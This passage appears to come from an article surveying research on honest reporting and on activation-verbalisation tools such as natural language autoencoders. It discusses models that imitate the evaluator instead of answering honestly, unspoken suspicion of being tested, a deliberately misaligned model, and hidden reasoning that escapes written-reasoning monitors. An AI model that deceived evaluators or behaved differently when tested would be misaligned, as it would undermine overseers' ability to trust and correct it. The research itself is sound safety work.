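These correspond to including hidden thefts in the vault's training data and leaving them out. The second result follows because an honest model with the right answer and a model that simulates the evaluator give the same answer, and earn the same reward, whenever the evaluator is right. Feedback on the answers can't separate them, so a training strategy that doesn't otherwise favour one could produce either.

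Friedl and colleagues summarise this by saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. This summary is somewhat broader than the theorem. In real training, inductive bias makes some solutions far more likely than others, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of failure, which could be 90 per cent or one in a million. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

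In another respect, the theorem understates the problem. It assumes that ontology identification is already solved, meaning that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables and every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question concerns something that has no counterpart among the model's variables.

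Harris and colleagues try to make a model more likely to report what it represents, without examining its internals. During training they tell the model how reliable the feedback on each example is, and after training they tell it that the evaluator is ideal. In one test, a model judged users' answers to simple addition problems, and the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer varied with how easily the evaluator was swayed. When the researchers described a strict evaluator, a kind the model had not seen in training, it was right 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. But the model learned to follow the descriptions well in only six of nine training runs. The task was also easier than the vault, because some of the training rewards already favoured the correct answer and people can check the sums themselves.

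### Turning activations into text

Several recent tools give a model's activations to a language model and have it describe them. *LatentQA* trains a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations, using some answers that researchers know from the text that produced them. For example, if the original model was instructed to talk like a pirate, the right answer to "What style will the reply have?" is "a pirate's". Later versions, called activation oracles, are also trained to reconstruct the surrounding text. Like the reporter in the vault example, these methods can learn only from cases where someone already knows what the activations encode.

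The Jacobian lens needs no such answers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a network changes when each entry of an activation changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, which gives one linear map per layer from activations to words. If raising an entry by 1 raises the score of "Texas" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, the average is 2, and the lens tends to read "Texas" from activations where that entry is large. Some positions make the average very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations, computed a separate map for each group and gave little weight to the groups with poor readings. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

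A list of words can't easily express a concept that takes a phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases instead. As a check, the researchers rank the same candidate phrases using an activation from another text. If the ranking didn't change, it would reflect the candidates rather than the activation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a free-form description of it. The second, a shortened copy called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training both to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² rewards descriptions that preserve information about h. Anthropic explains that the test is indirect because nobody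 knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly.

The score is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. For three Claude models it reached 0.6 to 0.8. Some of the missing 20 to 40 per cent may be information that is hard to put into English, but the score can't distinguish this from a poorly trained verbaliser.

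### Does a good reconstruction make a true description?

If the verbaliser wrote "California" whenever an activation represented Texas, and vice versa, the reconstructor could learn the swap and the score would be just as high. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a successful reconstruction shows the text is enough to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

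Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting away from the style of the summaries. The descriptions therefore stay in ordinary English because of the summaries and the penalty, rather than because of the reconstruction.

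Interventions can rule out some false descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbaliser's description of the model's activation mentioned a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. If the verbaliser had used these words in a private code, the edit would probably have had some other effect. The steering worked only about half the time.

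Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Suspicion of being tested appeared in the descriptions more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the tool can detect unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing *artificial-looking prompt* would behave the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by trying the tool on realistic conversations that are openly labelled as tests, and on artificial-looking ones that are plainly real requests.

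The descriptions also include invented details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but there is no equivalent check for an invented step in the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for general themes, and for claims that recur over several neighbouring words, which are more likely to be true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such errors through training, and has its decoder write a description that doesn't depend on any particular question.

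The most convincing descriptions have led researchers to discoveries they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, automated investigators had to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Those with access to the descriptions found the cause more often than those with other tools, and could find it without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

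Anthropic already uses such descriptions when it audits models before release. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's activations directly.
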